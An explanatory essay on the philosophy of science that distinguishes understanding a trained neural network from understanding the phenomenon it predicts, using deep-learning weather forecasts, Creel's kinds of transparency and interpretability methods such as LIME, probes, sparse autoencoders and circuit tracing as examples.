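# Understanding a trained model versus understanding the phenomenon it models

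## How does understanding a network differ from understanding what it predicts?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure has tuned to examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Scientists use neural networks to forecast the weather, work out the shapes of proteins and predict how judges will decide, often without knowing how the network arrives at its answers. Philosophers of science therefore distinguish understanding the trained model from understanding the phenomenon, and a person may understand one, both or neither. The trained model (or network) is the fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs that remains once the tuning stops. The phenomenon is the natural or social process that the data come from and that scientists wanted to know about.

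### A weather network

Weather forecasting is a good first case because meteorologists understood a fair amount about storms before any network forecast one. Traditionally, forecasters write equations for how air, heat and moisture move, estimate the current state of the atmosphere, and have a computer step the equations forward. Weyn, Durran and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models*, replaced these equations with a neural network. Its inputs were six quantities on a global grid at two times six hours apart, including the temperature two metres above the ground and the water vapour in the column of air overhead, along with incoming sunlight, terrain height and a map of land and sea. The network predicted the same six quantities six and twelve hours later, and the researchers extended the forecast to six weeks by feeding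 its output back in as input.

Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It multiplies the input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this layer after layer. This network has about 2.7 million weights, which start as small random values. During training, the network makes a forecast from a past state of the atmosphere, and a program measures the forecast's error over the next 24 hours, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. These steps repeat for six to eight days of computing. Nobody wrote in a rule about fronts or cyclones, yet tropical cyclones appeared when the researchers let the trained network run freely for a simulated year.

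A network could predict the weather in its training data well by memorising it, so Weyn and colleagues tested theirs on data from 2017 and 2018, which they had kept out of the training. Good performance on new data is called generalisation, and a network needs it to be useful.

The philosopher Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), picks out these networks because their makers used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather to build them. They did use some, since Weyn and colleagues chose some of their six quantities for meteorological reasons. They also trained on a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the centre estimates the state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a short forecast. That forecast traditionally comes from a physics-based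 model, so some physics reaches the network through its training data.

Beisbart also calls the resulting predictions only slightly worse than the centre's own. That is roughly true for forecasts four to six weeks ahead, but at two weeks the centre's physics-based forecasts were distinctly better. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the centre's own experimental network now matches its physics-based system from the second week to the sixth.

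### Four questions about one storm

On 11 September 2017 Hurricane Irma lay over the south-eastern United States. A forecast that Weyn and colleagues started four and a half days earlier has a storm there too, somewhat too weak and too far north. Someone looking at that forecast could ask four different things:

- Why did these weights, given that input, produce a storm in that place?
- Why does this way of training produce a good forecaster?
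- Is the forecast right?
- Why did Irma form, and why did it go where it went?

Only the question about Irma's own history is about the weather.

The question about the weights is about a particular calculation, and its answer may differ between networks. Weyn and colleagues made 32 networks by training eight times from different random starting values and keeping four snapshots from each run. The networks have different weights but forecast about equally well. An explanation of how one network arrived at the storm in its forecast may not hold for another, but the causes of Irma itself don't depend on which network is studied.

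Explaining why the training works would tell us something about how networks learn. Training penalised errors over only the first 24 hours of a forecast and did not require the planet's energy budget to balance. As the forecasts ran on for weeks, the errors in regional temperature grew, but their global average shrank. Weyn and colleagues, who built the networks, call this "interesting and perhaps surprising".

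We can check the forecast by comparing its map with a map of what happened. This takes weather observations, but no understanding of networks or hurricanes. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge accepts the philosophers Durán and Formanek's point that enough testing may justify relying on a computer model's outputs even when its workings are unknown.

A good test record supports trust mainly in conditions like those of the tests. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined how three well-known weather networks performed when heat, cold or wind in 2018 and 2020 broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, counted by grid cell and time of day. Over all the weather of that year, most of the networks were more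 accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model. On the records, they were less accurate than it at almost every lead time, and their errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if something limited how extreme their forecasts could be. Without looking inside the networks, the study showed that they generalised to new days, but much less well to kinds of day that the training years did not contain.

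Meteorologists explain a hurricane such as Irma by the warm sea that feeds it heat and moisture, and its path by the winds that steer it. The network had no sea temperatures among its inputs, only the air temperature just above the water as a stand-in, yet it produced a passable Irma. The networks also missed the weak El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific, that began in the autumn of 2018, probably because they had no ocean data. The missing data would explain the networks' error, but not why the Pacific warmed.

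### Opacity

People call networks like these black boxes even though anyone with the file can read every weight. Reading the weights does not help much. According to Beisbart and Räz (2022) in *Philosophy of science at sea*, this is because so many artificial neurons affect one another in such complicated ways that scientists cannot easily match the activity inside the network to features they recognise in the data.

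The standard definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009), which predates the current wave of networks and is about simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", that is, the elements that matter for knowing or understanding it. The same process may therefore be opaque to a meteorologist and clear to a programmer, or opaque this year and clear the next. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if humans, by their nature, could never know all of its relevant elements, and thinks that most computer simulations are like this because no human could check so many steps. Transparency, the opposite of opacity, comes in different kinds, since a person can know which algorithm a program carries out, how the code carries it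 out, or what happened in a single run.

Durán takes "relevant" to mean relevant to justifying the result, in which case nothing that matters might be hidden in a well-tested network. Boge finds this too narrow and also counts whatever people need to understand the model. Both readings are useful. A householder deciding whether to board up the windows doesn't need to know how a reliable forecasting model works inside, but a researcher studying why it forecast too weak a storm does.

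### Data and phenomena

A network's outputs are numbers, which are rarely what scientists want to explain. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes data from phenomena, using the melting point of lead as an example. Lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. Scientists estimate this value by averaging many thermometer readings, which scatter a little even when the equipment works properly. The readings are data, and the fact that lead melts at this temperature is a phenomenon. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at that temperature, but not why a particular reading came out slightly high, because the reading also depends on the purity of the sample, how the thermometer works, and how someone applied and read it.

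Beisbart applies the distinction between data and phenomena to the weather networks. Their outputs resemble data in that they are lists of values on a grid. A thunderstorm is a pattern in those values. Many different lists could contain one, and much of any given list is irrelevant to it, so someone still has to recognise the storm. The gap is smaller for networks that output a label such as "thunderstorm". A network could thus reproduce the data very closely and still leave its users to identify the phenomenon and then explain it.

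### Two ways of understanding something

"Understanding" has more than one sense. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is the case, such as why Hurricane Irma formed, by grasping a correct explanation of it. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts or aspects of a subject fit together. Beisbart, following the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, gives ferromagnetism as an example. Understanding it means seeing how temperature, a magnet's visible behaviour and the physics of its smallest parts are connected. Some of these connections are explanatory, while others are looser, as when two things tend to occur together or one is evidence for the other.

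The looser kind of connection is the easiest for an opaque network to supply. A forecaster who has worked with a weather network for years may come to sense which conditions lead it to predict storms. If the network is reliable, Beisbart would say the forecaster has some objectual understanding of the weather, but no explanatory understanding, because the forecaster has no explanation to grasp.

Philosophers disagree about whether objectual understanding, the understanding of a subject matter, requires explanation. Beisbart and Räz allow that it may not. Strevens (2013) holds in *No Understanding without Explanation* that it does, at least in science. The dispute affects how much understanding a network can offer. If Strevens is right, someone who has learned only which atmospheric conditions occur together has learned something useful but does not yet understand the atmosphere.

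### The same line, drawn earlier for theories

The distinction between understanding a model and understanding a phenomenon has a precedent in philosophical work on theories. According to Boge, Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a theory when they can use it, and understand a phenomenon when they have an adequate explanation of it that rests on a theory they understand. For Strevens, understanding a theory means being able to construct, or at least grasp, a range of potential explanations that the theory would give, while understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation. Potential explanations need not be correct, so a person can understand a false theory. A historian can understand how Ptolemy's circles account for the wanderings of Mars, but someone who had only Ptolemy's account would not understand why Mars moves as it does.

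Both philosophers hold that understanding a phenomenon depends on somebody understanding a theory of it. Understanding a network may likewise lead to understanding what it predicts, but a weight in the seventh layer of a weather network does not, on its face, refer to anything in the atmosphere. The terms of a physical theory, such as force or pressure, do refer to things in the world, so anyone who learns to use the theory also learns claims about the world.

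### Four combinations

Each combination of understanding and not understanding has real examples.

| | Scientists understand the phenomenon | Scientists do not understand the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists understand the model** | The equation of a simple pendulum | Ray Fair's equation for US presidential elections |
| **Scientists do not understand the model** | A network that imitates simulations of the universe | Deep Patient, a network that predicts disease from hospital records |

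The pendulum's equation is short, every term stands for something physical, and a student can work out its consequences on paper. The builders of a physics-based weather simulation also know the equations they put in, but no human can follow all the steps from those equations to the forecast, so the computation is opaque in Humphreys's sense even where the physics is clear.

Since the 1970s, the Yale economist Ray Fair has predicted the vote in American presidential elections from a short formula based mainly on economic growth, inflation and incumbency. Anyone can calculate by hand exactly how much an extra point of growth changes the forecast, but that doesn't show why growth affects votes. Voters may reward competence, they may simply feel better off, or good times may keep strong challengers out of the race. The formula could look the same in each case, so understanding it doesn't help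 in choosing between these explanations.

People can understand a phenomenon without understanding the network that predicts it. Beisbart takes an example from the philosopher Meskhidze, in which researchers trained a network to reproduce the results of computer simulations of how matter is spread through the universe. Physicists wrote the equations in those simulations, so they can explain why matter clumps even if they don't know how the network works. The weather networks of Weyn and colleagues are similar, since meteorologists understand a good deal about storms but owe that understanding to physics, not to the networks. By contrast, Beisbart cites Deep Patient as a network that people applied where explanatory knowledge is poor.

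Fair's formula shows that understanding a model is not enough to understand the phenomenon. The imitation universe shows that people can understand a phenomenon without understanding every model that predicts it. Neither example settles the case that scientists care about most, in which a network predicts something that nobody yet understands and they hope to learn from it. Must they understand the network first? If they did, would they also understand the phenomenon, or would they only know more about the network? Could anybody understand the network without already knowing a good deal about the phenomenon, and would that knowledge be enough?

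Weyn and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that a network like theirs could be used to study how predictable the atmosphere is. Calculus can be used to find how much any of the network's forecast values would change if any input changed slightly, a calculation that is difficult to set up for the large physics-based models. These sensitivities describe the network, and showing that they also describe the atmosphere requires a further argument.

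## In what ways can a network be transparent?

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing a system's algorithm, knowing its code and knowing a single run of it. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as a method for sorting a list of names, that programmers can write in code in many ways. Creel focuses on systems that puzzle the skilled people who build and use them, and leaves aside code that companies keep secret and readers who never learned to program.

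### Algorithm, code and run

Functional transparency, which Creel also calls algorithmic transparency, is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns an input into an output. A programmer who writes code by hand normally starts with an algorithm in mind, but can lose track of it. Creel's example, taken from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, is climate modelling. Climate modellers build a large model from smaller ones of the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice, clouds and vegetation. When a new part disrupts the others, they may patch the code until the model runs again. Such a patch, which programmers call a kludge, has no basis in any theory of clouds or oceans, and it stays because the model breaks without it. After years of kludges, the program may no longer follow the model's tidy description on paper.

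Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Creel's example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe. She says scientists implemented the same mathematical model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors when they compared the results. The survey's own paper, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), describes a comparison between two larger analysis programs, CosmoSIS and CosmoLike. It reports faults in both, including imprecise integration and subtle coding errors that would probably have stayed hidden without such thorough testing. CosmoSIS uses CAMB for part of its work, according to *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021), but the errors may have been in the code around the packages rather than in CLASS or CAMB. Either way, Creel's point holds, because the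 scientists knew which calculation they wanted but did not know that their code was doing something slightly different.

Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere to measure the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays there can strike the electronics and flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1. This can corrupt the data even when the algorithm and code are correct. Engineers protect these telescopes with circuits that resist bit flips and can detect and repair those that occur.

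Bad data can do the same damage as bad hardware. Some American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some of these scores depend partly on the number of earlier arrests. If the police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that bias. A defendant would not find the bias by studying the algorithm and the code, because it comes from the arrest records.

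Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The cosmologists knew their algorithm but not their code, and a balloon team might know both and still miss a flipped bit. An engineer could also have a full log of one run of a program without knowing what the program does in general. Her claim is harder to accept for structural transparency, which she defines as knowing how the code carries out an algorithm. It is difficult to see how anyone could know that without knowing the algorithm. Her argument does show that someone can take a program apart, line by line or function by function, and still not know its algorithm.

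### Why following every step is not enough

Creel rejects Humphreys's earlier suggestion that a computation would become transparent if we could slow it down until a person could examine each step. Speed is not the obstacle, Creel argues, because a programmer can read the log of a fast program after it has finished. Length is a more serious obstacle, since some mathematical proofs depend on a computer checking thousands of separate cases, and a person checking them by hand might die before finishing. Even someone who did finish might not see how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each one contributed.

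The computer scientist Zachary Lipton sets a more practical standard in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can use an input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, is simulatable only if it is shallow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models that people can read directly, therefore limits the depth of its standard decision trees.

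Creel objects to Lipton's view because following one prediction shows only how the model handled one input. A huge program might have a single easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message, and following that path wouldn't make the program transparent. Requiring a person to follow every path doesn't help much, because the possible inputs are endless. To be sure of covering them all, the person would need a map of the program's parts and how they work together, which would already give them structural transparency.

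### A network small enough to read

All this is easier to see in a network of two artificial neurons. Two switches, each either off (0) or on (1), feed a network that should output 1 when exactly one of them is on. Both of these networks do the job:

- Network A: max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- Network B: max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The switches are x₁ and x₂, and max(0, …) turns any negative number into zero, as the neurons in many networks do. Network A counts the switches that are on and subtracts two if both are. Network B measures how far each switch exceeds the other. Anyone can work through either formula in a few seconds, so both networks are simulatable. They give the same answer at all four on/off settings, so someone who saw only those inputs and outputs could not tell which network was in the box. But they are different algorithms, and their answers can differ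 when the switches are set between off and on. With both switches at 0.5, network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0.

A reader can work back from the weights of a two-neuron network to its algorithm. This takes effort even in rather small networks because, as Boge notes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute. Doing it by eye is hopeless for the weather network, which has 2.7 million weights. Its code is still open, and the run is about as open as a run can be, since a programmer can record the activity of every neuron for a given input and reproduce the forecast exactly. But the network lacks functional transparency. Creel says that an observer of a large image classifier would not know why it classified a picture correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. The interpretability team at Anthropic,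 a company that builds large language models, says much the same of these models on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*: "nobody really knows how they work internally".

The code is also slightly less transparent than it looks. Boge points out that standard machine learning libraries only approximate many mathematical functions, and that users usually don't see which approximation they are getting.

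The algorithm nobody knows is the learned algorithm, which is whatever the finished weights do to an input. Researchers wrote the training procedure, called the learning algorithm, and know it in full, but nobody wrote the learned algorithm. A researcher could know everything about how the two-switch network would learn and still have to look at the weights to find out whether the result was network A or network B.

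The literature uses "algorithmic transparency" in two senses. Lipton uses it to mean transparency of the learning algorithm, whereas *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses it for the route from input to output. Creel's "functional transparency" covers both. A claim that a network is "algorithmically transparent" may therefore mean only that its makers know how they trained it.

### What the network has learned

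Creel's three kinds of knowledge are all about a computation. Since 2022, Boge has distinguished how a network works from what it has learned, meaning the information it extracts from its data. Boge thinks that networks are opaque in this second way too, as people may barely be able to recognise that information in the data.

An experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) shows the difference. They trained networks to sort records of particle collisions according to whether a known or a new particle had been involved. Physicists do this partly by working out the mass of a short-lived particle that decayed before it reached the detector. To test whether a network also relied on this mass, the researchers adjusted the statistics of the data so that the mass no longer helped to tell the two kinds of collision apart. In one version of the task, the network then failed completely.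 In another, it was reduced to guessing only after they also removed a second quantity, related to the angles at which particles flew off. Boge concludes that the network had discovered these quantities by itself. The experiment shows that the network needed the information, but it didn't require looking at the network's weights, and it doesn't show that anything inside the network corresponds neatly to a mass.

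By contrast, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, whose work Beisbart and Räz discuss, proposed a theory about how networks learn. In their theory, networks do well on new data because training balances predicting accurately with compressing the input. If they are right, that explains something about networks in general. But it would be just as true of a network that sorts dots on a sphere as of one that forecasts hurricanes, so we can't learn anything about hurricanes from it.

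A mass, on the other hand, is a property of particles. This is why only an answer to Boge's "what" question can tell us about the phenomenon: it identifies features of the data, which may correspond to something in the world. But a network can also learn an accident of how the data were collected, and then even an excellent account of what it has learned will describe that accident rather than the phenomenon.

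### Relating outputs to inputs

The many interpretability methods yield different kinds of knowledge. Saliency maps are among the simplest. A saliency map is a picture, computed with calculus, of how much the output would change if each part of one input changed slightly. For the forecast of Hurricane Irma, it would shade the places where a small change in the starting conditions would most strengthen or weaken the storm. The many variants all give a small piece of functional transparency, namely how the output responds to small changes around a single input.

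Heat maps are also fragile. Páez collects the evidence in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. Kindermans and colleagues (2019) added the same constant to all the input data, which didn't affect the network's performance but caused several methods to attribute its output to the wrong features. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) altered images too slightly for people to notice, and the network's labels stayed the same, but the explanations changed a great deal. Even maps that work as intended can be ambiguous. For one network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, the heat map marks a region of the lung containing both things a radiologist would consider relevant and things they wouldn't. The map doesn't show which of them mattered, so a doctor is likely to fill in the answer they already had in mind.

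LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works by putting a simple formula in the place of the network. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, explains the procedure. Suppose a network has labelled a photograph "wolf". LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different patches greyed out, and runs the network on each of them. Then it fits a weighted sum to the results:

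g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, z₂ does the same for the second patch, and so on. LIME chooses the numbers w₀, w₁, w₂, ... so that g comes as close as possible to the network's own outputs, giving most weight to the copies that are most like the original photograph. The patches with the largest numbers are the explanation. In an example from the paper that introduced LIME, those patches showed snow. The wolves in the training photographs stood in snow more often than the huskies did, and the network had learned to tell the two apart by the background.

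Creel counts LIME as a source of functional transparency, though only for the decision at hand. That seems generous. In the two-switch networks, with the first switch on and the second off, LIME would flip the switches and show that the first raises the output and the second lowers it. The result would be the same for networks A and B, because their outputs match at every setting LIME tries. If the second switch were on instead, the effects would reverse for both networks. So LIME shows how a network behaves near one input, and networks with different algorithms can behave alike there. Creel partly concedes this when she says that the original system never builds a linear model in reaching its decision.

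LIME shares some of the fragility of saliency maps. It picks its altered copies at random, and Páez notes that repeating the sampling can give a different explanation. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that people can deliberately fool LIME.

In Creel's other example, Google researchers began with an image of random noise and changed it repeatedly, each time keeping the version that the network scored as more like a dumbbell. The resulting dumbbells had arms attached, presumably because few of the training photographs showed a dumbbell that nobody was lifting. Creel classes this as run transparency, which makes sense if the run is the training run, since the images revealed a peculiarity of the training photographs. They equally revealed something about what the network had learned. The usual remedy is to retrain the network with better pictures, because the arms don't belong to any one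 group of neurons that a programmer could edit.

### Reading the activity inside

Other methods examine what happens between input and output. A probe is a small model that researchers train on a network's internal activity. For example, the weather network of Weyn and colleagues never received sea temperatures. To test whether it nonetheless worked out something like them, a researcher could record one layer's activity on many past days and fit a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the sea temperature. If the sum also predicts well on new days, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. This partly answers what the network has learned, but a network can carry information that it never uses, and a probe that is too powerful can work out the sea temperature even if the network has not. A more convincing test is to alter the activity that the probe reads and see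 whether the forecast changes as expected.

Researchers who use a probe have to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the network's own categories. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a pattern across many of them. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to pull the patterns apart. It takes the list of activities a from one layer, turns it into a much longer list of "features" f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original list from those few features. Training minimises

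‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where â is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises the use of features, and the number λ sets how strongly. Researchers then collect the passages of text on which a feature is most active, and give it a name such as "legal language" if the passages have something in common.

When this goes well, it supplies the list of meaningful parts that structural transparency requires. But the rebuilt activity is only an approximation, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the errors in rebuilding among the method's main weaknesses. In one test on OpenAI's GPT-4, substituting the rebuilt activity for the original reduced the model's performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently missed much that the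 model relies on.

Opinion on sparse autoencoders has divided since then. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and made them a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues more broadly that it is more promising to pick concrete problems in AI safety and use whatever helps with them. Anthropic has continued to use sparse autoencoders, and a June 2026 post in its *Circuits Updates* described them as "a valuable tool", though the company asks readers to treat these posts like remarks at a lab meeting. A May 2026 post in the same series reports that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help to predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour, which suggests that a feature can have a clear name but little effect.

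Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced for language models in 2025, tries to show how features affect one another. The researchers train a more readable replacement for parts of the model, built from sparse features, and run it on a single prompt. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and draw a diagram of the links, leaving out the weak ones. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the diagram led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, its output was "Sacramento".

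That is impressive evidence of an intermediate step, and it comes closer than the other methods to showing an algorithm at work. But it holds for one prompt at a time, and the researchers said they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The diagram also directly describes only the stand-in, so experiments like the one with California are needed to show that the original model does the same.

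### Models of models

Stand-ins are therefore common in this field, and critics object to them in general because they compute a different function from the network. LIME's weighted sum, for example, sometimes gives a different output from the network's. Babic and colleagues (2021) call such explanations "fool's gold", because people think they understand the network when they have only a plausible story. Beisbart and Räz describe the underlying problem as a dilemma: a completely accurate explanation of a large network would be as complicated as the network, and anything simpler would be partly false.

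Fleisher accepts that LIME's formula differs from the model it explains and makes mistakes, but denies that this rules out understanding. Scientists often use false models. The ideal gas law treats a gas as if its molecules took up hardly any space and did not attract each other. No gas is like that, but a student who learns the law comes to understand why a gas presses harder on its container when heated. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher considers LIME's formula an idealised model too, although its target is another model instead of a gas.

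LIME's explanations resemble idealised scientific models in more than their simplicity. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, from which a competent reader can infer that it makes little difference in ordinary conditions. Readers can draw the same inference about the parts of a photograph that LIME greys out. Idealisations can also leave out things that do matter. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with blood from their own hunt, and biologists explain this with a model that assumes there are infinitely many bats and that they reproduce asexually. These false assumptions remove the effects of chance and let biologists see how bats benefit from returning favours. LIME ignores large changes to the input for a similar reason, since someone who narrowly missed getting a loan wants to know which small changes would have been enough.

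Fleisher's argument counters the claim that a false model can never help anyone understand a network, but it doesn't show that LIME usually helps. Physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, such as at high pressure, whereas someone reading a LIME explanation seldom knows how far from the original input it still holds. Fleisher admits that explanation methods often give different answers about which features mattered most. LIME may rank one feature highest, while SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide credit among features, ranks another highest. He concludes that good explanations may be rare now, and that this is a reason to improve the methods.

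Páez is more doubtful about LIME, and prefers surrogates that imitate a network's behaviour over all its inputs, such as a short decision tree or list of rules. He also denies that these surrogates are idealisations of either usual kind. Scientists adopt some idealisations because the full calculation is too hard, and hope to remove them later, but a surrogate without its simplifications would just be the original network. Other idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez thinks surrogates can't be like this because many surrogates, using different features, can be equally accurate, and there is no fact to decide between them.

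This last step is doubtful. Many formulas may predict the same data equally well, but a particular network has particular weights, and anyone can change a feature to check whether the network's output depends on it. One of Páez's examples shows why this check matters. Jung and colleagues (2017) found that a checklist with two items, a defendant's age and any earlier failure to appear in court, did as well as an opaque model with 64 features for judges deciding whom to release before trial. But they made the checklist from court records, not from the opaque model, so its success is no evidence that the model relies on the same two features.

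For Páez, a person understands a model if they can use it, anticipate what it would do in other cases and get the results they want from it. Researchers can test this kind of understanding. Bastani and colleagues (2017) extracted a decision tree from an opaque model that classifies patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes, then asked people to answer questions using the tree. Participants identified high-risk groups of patients more accurately with the tree than with a list of rules. Experiments like this are too rare. Of 117 papers that evaluated one popular type of explanation, only 36 included a study with users.

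By this standard, a surrogate can give real understanding of a network, as long as someone has checked it against the network over the relevant range of inputs. Checking is easier than in most of science, because a researcher can run the network on as many invented patients as they like. But this is an understanding of how the network behaves, not of how it produces that behaviour. Someone who knows that a box outputs 1 when exactly one switch is on can use the box, but won't know what it will do if a switch sticks halfway.

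Páez suggests that patients could also use the diabetes tree to decide how to live, since it shows that lower cholesterol together with less smoking moves a patient towards the low-risk class. But Bastani and colleagues fitted the tree to the model, so it only shows how patients could change the model's classification. Whether the same changes would make them less likely to get diabetes depends on their bodies.

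## Which scientific aims need which kind of transparency?

Different aims require different kinds of transparency, and some may require hardly any. A hospital that wants to know which of its patients will develop diabetes may only need a network that predicts accurately in tests. A researcher who wants to know why they develop it has to use the network to learn about the disease itself. Scientists also use networks to find new hypotheses, and they sometimes need to check whether a network has learned a spurious pattern.

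### Prediction

The best-known case for predicting without transparency is in Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018). It responds to the sceptical argument that a person is justified in believing a result only if they can check the steps that led to it. Nobody can check all the steps of a large computation, so on this view nobody is justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek deny that checking the steps is necessary. They use process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computers, so researchers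 may believe a result if a reliable computation produced it.

They still need grounds for thinking that the computation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with the world.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build different models and see whether they agree. Ajelli and colleagues did this with two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of which followed individual people while the other moved groups of people between regions. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, although its size differed by 5 to 10%.
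- **Track record.** Some modelling techniques have a long history of successes and failures.
- **Expert judgement.** This is the weakest of the four on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

A researcher who relies on a verification procedure should also have reasons to think it works, and the two philosophers admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

They were writing about simulations, whose equations scientists choose. A network has no theory of the weather or the body for a programmer to verify, so judging its reliability depends more on testing. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and adds that good test scores are only one sign of reliability. Others come from sound research practice and scrutiny by a scientific community. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory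 to people working with AI systems, and treats a team that does better than the person or the AI would alone as a further sign of reliability.

Durán uses a notorious example to show why scores are not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of convicted or wanted people. It reached an AUC of 0.954. The AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen photograph from the convicted or wanted group higher than a randomly chosen one from the other group, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán treats the figure as the share of photographs classified correctly, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the real labels were correlated with something in the photographs.

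Durán argues that the network still gave nobody a reason to believe that a person was a criminal, since a face is no basis for that belief. This is surely right, but it means a reliabilist can't rely on the test record alone. Durán also thinks transparency wouldn't have helped, although a footnote concedes a defender of explanation methods could disagree. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West suspected that the network had learned to detect slight smiles, because the two groups of photographs came from different kinds of source. Finding out which features the network used would have been a good way to test that suspicion.

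Critics of reliabilism think the problem goes beyond a few bad studies. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a network's success on held-out data can't by itself justify relying on it. The same training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use. Researchers could discard the worse ones if they could see what each had learned, but opacity makes that hard. In many fields, extreme events are also much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set will miss some kinds. The weather networks had the same problem, doing badly on record-breaking heat despite excellent average scores. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but not in the way we are justified in trusting a thermometer or a human expert. Philosophers have yet to work out what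 this other kind of justification is.

In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen raises the related worry that relying on a network is "blind" because a network can't take responsibility for its work. Scientists routinely depend on each other's work without checking it, but the people they depend on can take responsibility for it.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that scientists have to compare a model with reasonable alternatives to estimate how far off its predictions might be, and have to examine the models' assumptions to decide which alternatives are reasonable. They don't have to follow the computation. For example, experts can assess a physics simulation by reviewing the few equations behind it. But a neural network may have billions of weights, and since nobody knows which details matter,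 Scorzato counts all of the weights as assumptions. The network's confidence estimates are a poor substitute for this analysis, because researchers can alter an image too slightly for people to notice and the network will misclassify it with over 99% confidence.

Scorzato admits that simple scientific models also rest on assumptions that testing can't fully establish. Experiments can show that some details of a network don't matter. For example, Weyn and colleagues' 32 networks scored similarly, which suggests that their random starting values made little difference to forecasts of ordinary weather, though the scores don't show whether those values would matter in a record heatwave.

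The objection has less force when people can check the outputs in another way, and Scorzato exempts such cases. A weather forecast, for example, can be checked against the next day's weather. But physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, have considered using networks to choose which collisions to record. According to Creel, the sorting system keeps only about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second, and nobody can go back to check whether the discarded ones included something important. Some physicists have called the move to less transparent sorting "a nightmare".

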